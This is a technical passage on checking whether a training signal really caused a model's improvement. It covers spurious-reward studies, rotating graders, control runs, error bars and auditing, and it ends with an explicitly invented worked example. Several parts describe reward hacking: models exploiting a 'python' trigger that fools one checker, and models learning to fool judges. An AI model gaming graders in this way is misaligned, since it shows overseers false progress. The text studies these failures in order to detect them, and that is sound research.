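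Switching between sources of reward during training should make any one weakness less rewarding to exploit. Suppose a developer switches at random between two checkers, and a trigger fools only one. A wrong answer with the trigger then earns reward half the time, while a right answer earns it every time. Egashira and colleagues' models stopped exploiting "python" under those conditions. A stricter version requires both checkers to accept an answer. This rejects more right answers, but in the arithmetic experiments, rejecting right answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones in a way the model could exploit, unless the rejections covered a whole kind of question and left the model nothing to learn from.

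Developers who refresh source-ordered pairs can do something similar by taking the rejected answers from a different model family in each round. A habit that distinguishes the student from one family may not distinguish it from the next, so the habit should compound more slowly. It will still compound if every family lacks it.

Two graders built from similar language models may share the errors that the model in training learns to trigger. A program that runs the code and a person who reads it are less likely to misjudge the same answers. Rotating between graders protects least against reward-seeking, because a model that can tell which grader it faces can adapt to each one.

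## Checking that the signal caused the change

A model's score can rise after training even when the training signal contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and decided each answer's reward by a coin toss. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards have a Youden's index of zero, so by the theory described earlier the model should only have drifted.

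A developer who saw a gain like this while testing a new source of rewards would probably have credited the source. But Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewards unrelated to correctness changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Where the gain came from

Part of the gain came from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the starting scores in this paper and several similar ones, and argued that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives the untrained model's score as 64.3% rather than 49.4%. From that baseline, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious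 Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the score by 19.4 points.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the rest. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% either way. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards then push the token's probability back up when it falls below the lower limit but never push it back down, so tokens that were already likely become more likely.

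In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this would favor the model's habit of writing Python code, which it can't run. It got 60.9% of its answers with code right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the reported gain. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, rewarding "python" ruined two other models, which did worse work when they wrote code.

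When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, though some runs still improved. By contrast, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that runs without clipping often improved and runs with it sometimes got worse. They also calculated that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and that the rest of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because random effects cancel while a consistent bias adds up. A bias one seventeenth the size of the random part would exceed it after about 300 answers.

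Wu and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test questions in earlier training. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards caused a collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the retrieval of memorized answers to particular layers of the model, and reports that strengthening or weakening some of the neurons involved raises or lowers the gain from contamination.

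Chen and colleagues instead emphasize the model's strength. A model that is mostly right has few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. In a group of $G$ answers with $n_c$ correct, they show that random rewards cost the correct answers an average of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in total reward, measured relative to the group's average. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But this is exactly what a perfect checker would have given the correct answers, so on average random rewards give them no push at all. The formula helps explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

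Their experiments are more persuasive. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no similar gain. So the effect isn't limited to Qwen, and contamination alone isn't enough to produce it. But Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama and its teacher show signs of having been trained on the test, so contamination could still have contributed.

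The newest experiments suggest that none of the three explanations is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated word problems and copies of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its original training. One copy, which scored 13.5% at the start, gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards. Because the problems were new, memorized answers are very unlikely to be the cause. Mao and colleagues then gave this copy and a slightly earlier one the same answers and random rewards. The later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the accuracy of the answers can't explain the difference either.

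The results also depended on the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. They suggest that random updates sometimes strengthen a skill the model has but rarely uses.

Gupta and Joshi call the question open, and it still is. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and the coding habit probably explains some of it, but neither explains OLMo's gains on new problems. Shao and colleagues say in their 2026 revision that such gains on Qwen can appear without any real improvement in capability. Whatever the explanation, preference training can have the same problem. For example, pairs that ranked wrong answers above right ones slightly improved a model's mathematics.

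### Controls

A developer can separate the effect of the signal from other effects of training by repeating the training with altered pairs or on another student.

| Control | Result that supports the signal | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels: keep every pair, but toss a coin for which answer is chosen | The change disappears | The prompts, the answers or the training method caused it |
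| Reversed pairs: swap chosen and rejected | The change reverses | Training has this effect whichever answer is chosen |
| No quality gap: keep the ordering by source, but use only pairs of equally good answers | The change disappears | The sources' style caused it |
| Another model family as the student | The change appears again | It depends on a quirk of one family, such as Qwen's coding habit |
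| A series of gap sizes | The change grows with the gap | It has nothing to do with the difference in quality |

Random labels are the closest match to Shao and colleagues' experiment, but under DPO they may change the student less than the real pairs do. Half of the labels match the real ordering and half reverse it, so the ideal margin is zero. Reversed pairs don't have this problem, because they train the student as strongly as the real pairs. Suppose the real pairs raise a score by 6 points and the reversed pairs lower it by 2. If the effects add up, the ordering accounts for 4 points of the gain, and training on this material adds the other 2 whatever the ordering.

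Reversing the pairs also reverses every other difference between the sources. If the chosen answers are shorter, the reversed pairs train the student to write longer ones, so a change caused by length will reverse just as one caused by quality would. Pairs with no quality gap can expose this. They are easiest to find among tasks with known answers, but a judge should still compare whole answers, because two correct results can come from reasoning of very different quality.

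Flipping a random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels scales the signal to 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 times its original strength. Three of these are the real, random and reversed conditions, so the full series needs only two more runs. Flipping labels weakens differences in style and quality together, so to test quality separately, the developer has to use several pairs of sources with different measured quality gaps and check whether the student's change follows the gap. The change may level off at wide gaps, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiments, which also included reversed and equal pairs.

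One student from each family is a small sample. Mao and colleagues found that the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points across twelve copies of OLMo 2 7B saved during the later part of its original training. So a change that appears in two families could still depend on when their developers stopped training.

For a fair comparison, the developer should also test the untrained model with several reasonable prompts and compare the trained model's result with the untrained model's best result. At least some of the test questions should be newer than the model.

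### Measuring the shift

The models before and after training should answer the same prompts, so that the developer can subtract one score from the other on each prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example. Suppose each model's scores on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the models had answered different questions, the variance of the difference would be 1/12 + 1/12, or 1/6. With the same questions, we subtract twice the covariance, which is 0.5 × 1/12, or 1/24:

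$$\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{12}-2\times\frac{1}{24}=\frac{1}{12}$$

Miller reports 1/9, a reduction of one third, but the formula gives a reduction of one half, as in the earlier example of paired answers. A reduction of one third would require a correlation of one third.

Pairing can't remove the randomness in a single answer. If a model solves a question half the time, one attempt scores either 0 or 1. In Miller's example, grading one attempt per question adds 1/6 to each model's variance, and pairing then lowers the variance of the difference only from 1/2 to 5/12. Averaging four attempts per question lowers the variance of the paired difference to 1/6. Dividing that variance by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error, which with 500 questions falls from 2.9 to 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the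 estimate. Miller advises against reducing the noise by making the model's sampling less random, because that changes the behavior under study.

Related prompts need another correction. In Blank and colleagues' test, for example, a model that was unsure of one fact might give way to all 11 objections to it, so these count as fewer than 11 independent results. Let $d_i$ be the change in score on prompt $i$, and $\bar d$ the average change over all $n$ prompts. The clustered standard error first adds up the deviations within each group $c$ of related prompts:

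$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

If deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, they add up before squaring and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one.

These error bars don't measure how much the result would vary if the developer trained the model again. Mao and colleagues' gain of 26.8 points was an average over eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they started. A developer who trained once would have had an even chance of seeing a large gain or almost none, with narrow error bars either way. The developer should therefore run every condition several times with different random seeds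 and report all the runs, not just the best.

With several conditions, some differences will look real by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's approach to any number of models. The score of model $m$ on question $i$ is

$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{i,m}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's advantage or disadvantage, $\delta_i$ reflects how easy the question is for all the models, and $\gamma_{i,m}$ is noise. Related questions get another shared term for their group. The analysis begins with one test of whether the models differ at all, and then compares pairs of models by a stricter standard.

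In a simulation with four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the usual 5% threshold found at least one false difference 19% of the time. Dividing the threshold by six cut this to 4.2%. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 differences passed the uncorrected test, and only three still passed after the correction. In a training experiment, the conditions replace the models, and the formula needs another term for the individual training run. Without that term, a lucky run can look like an effect of the condition.

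### Auditing the trained model's own answers

An error rate measured before training may not hold for the trained model's answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge graded medical answers by a list of criteria while a model trained on its verdicts. At the start, the judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited. That share later rose to 65%, so more of the apparent progress was false.

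The developer should therefore have a trusted judge compare a random sample of the trained model's answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts. The judge should not know which model wrote which answer, and should have had no part in the training signal. Even then, a model can learn to fool judges it wasn't trained against. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to exploit a second, supposedly more reliable judge while training against another one. People who can run the code or look up the facts are harder to fool.

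If 200 randomly sampled answers contain no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. On tasks that nobody can grade, the developer again has to extrapolate from easier tasks.

The developer should also report results by type of prompt, because an average can hide reversals in a model's scores just as it can in the training data. An average can also hide losses on individual problems. In another study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, models that learned from their own majority vote lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. Their accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose, presumably because they became more reliable on problems they could already solve. Giving each model several attempts per problem would reveal such losses.

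### A worked report

Suppose a developer has trained models on the pairs designed earlier to reduce flattery. The test uses 400 new essays that teachers have graded out of 10, half of them weak and half strong. A language model reads only the feedback and guesses the essay's grade. Before training, the feedback on weak essays implies a grade 1.8 points too high, and the feedback on strong essays is about right. The developer trains five models per condition, and the table shows the average change in the guessed grade (all the numbers are invented):

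| Training pairs | Weak essays | Strong essays |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| 25% of labels flipped | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Random labels | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reversed labels | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| No quality gap | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The main result is a difference of −0.8 between real and random labels on weak essays. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, five runs per condition give this difference a standard error of 0.13. If the difference varies between essays with a standard deviation of 1.5, using 200 essays adds a standard error of 0.11. The combined standard error is 0.17, and with so few runs the 95% interval is about −1.2 to −0.4. A student from a second family also changed by −0.7 with real labels. People who repeated the guesses on 200 answers, half from before training and half from after, found a drop of 0.8 on weak essays.

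Before training, the developer wrote down the results that would count as failure:

- The interval for the main result includes zero.
- Reversed labels also lower the guessed grade on weak essays.
- Pairs with no quality gap produce at least half of the change.
- People find less than half of the drop that the language model found.
- The guessed grade on strong essays falls by more than 0.3.

The last condition matters because the overall average could hide that failure. In the table, the average change across all 400 essays with real labels is −0.45. If the guessed grade had also fallen by 0.9 on strong essays, the average change would have been −0.9, which would look like twice the improvement even though the model had only become harsher.
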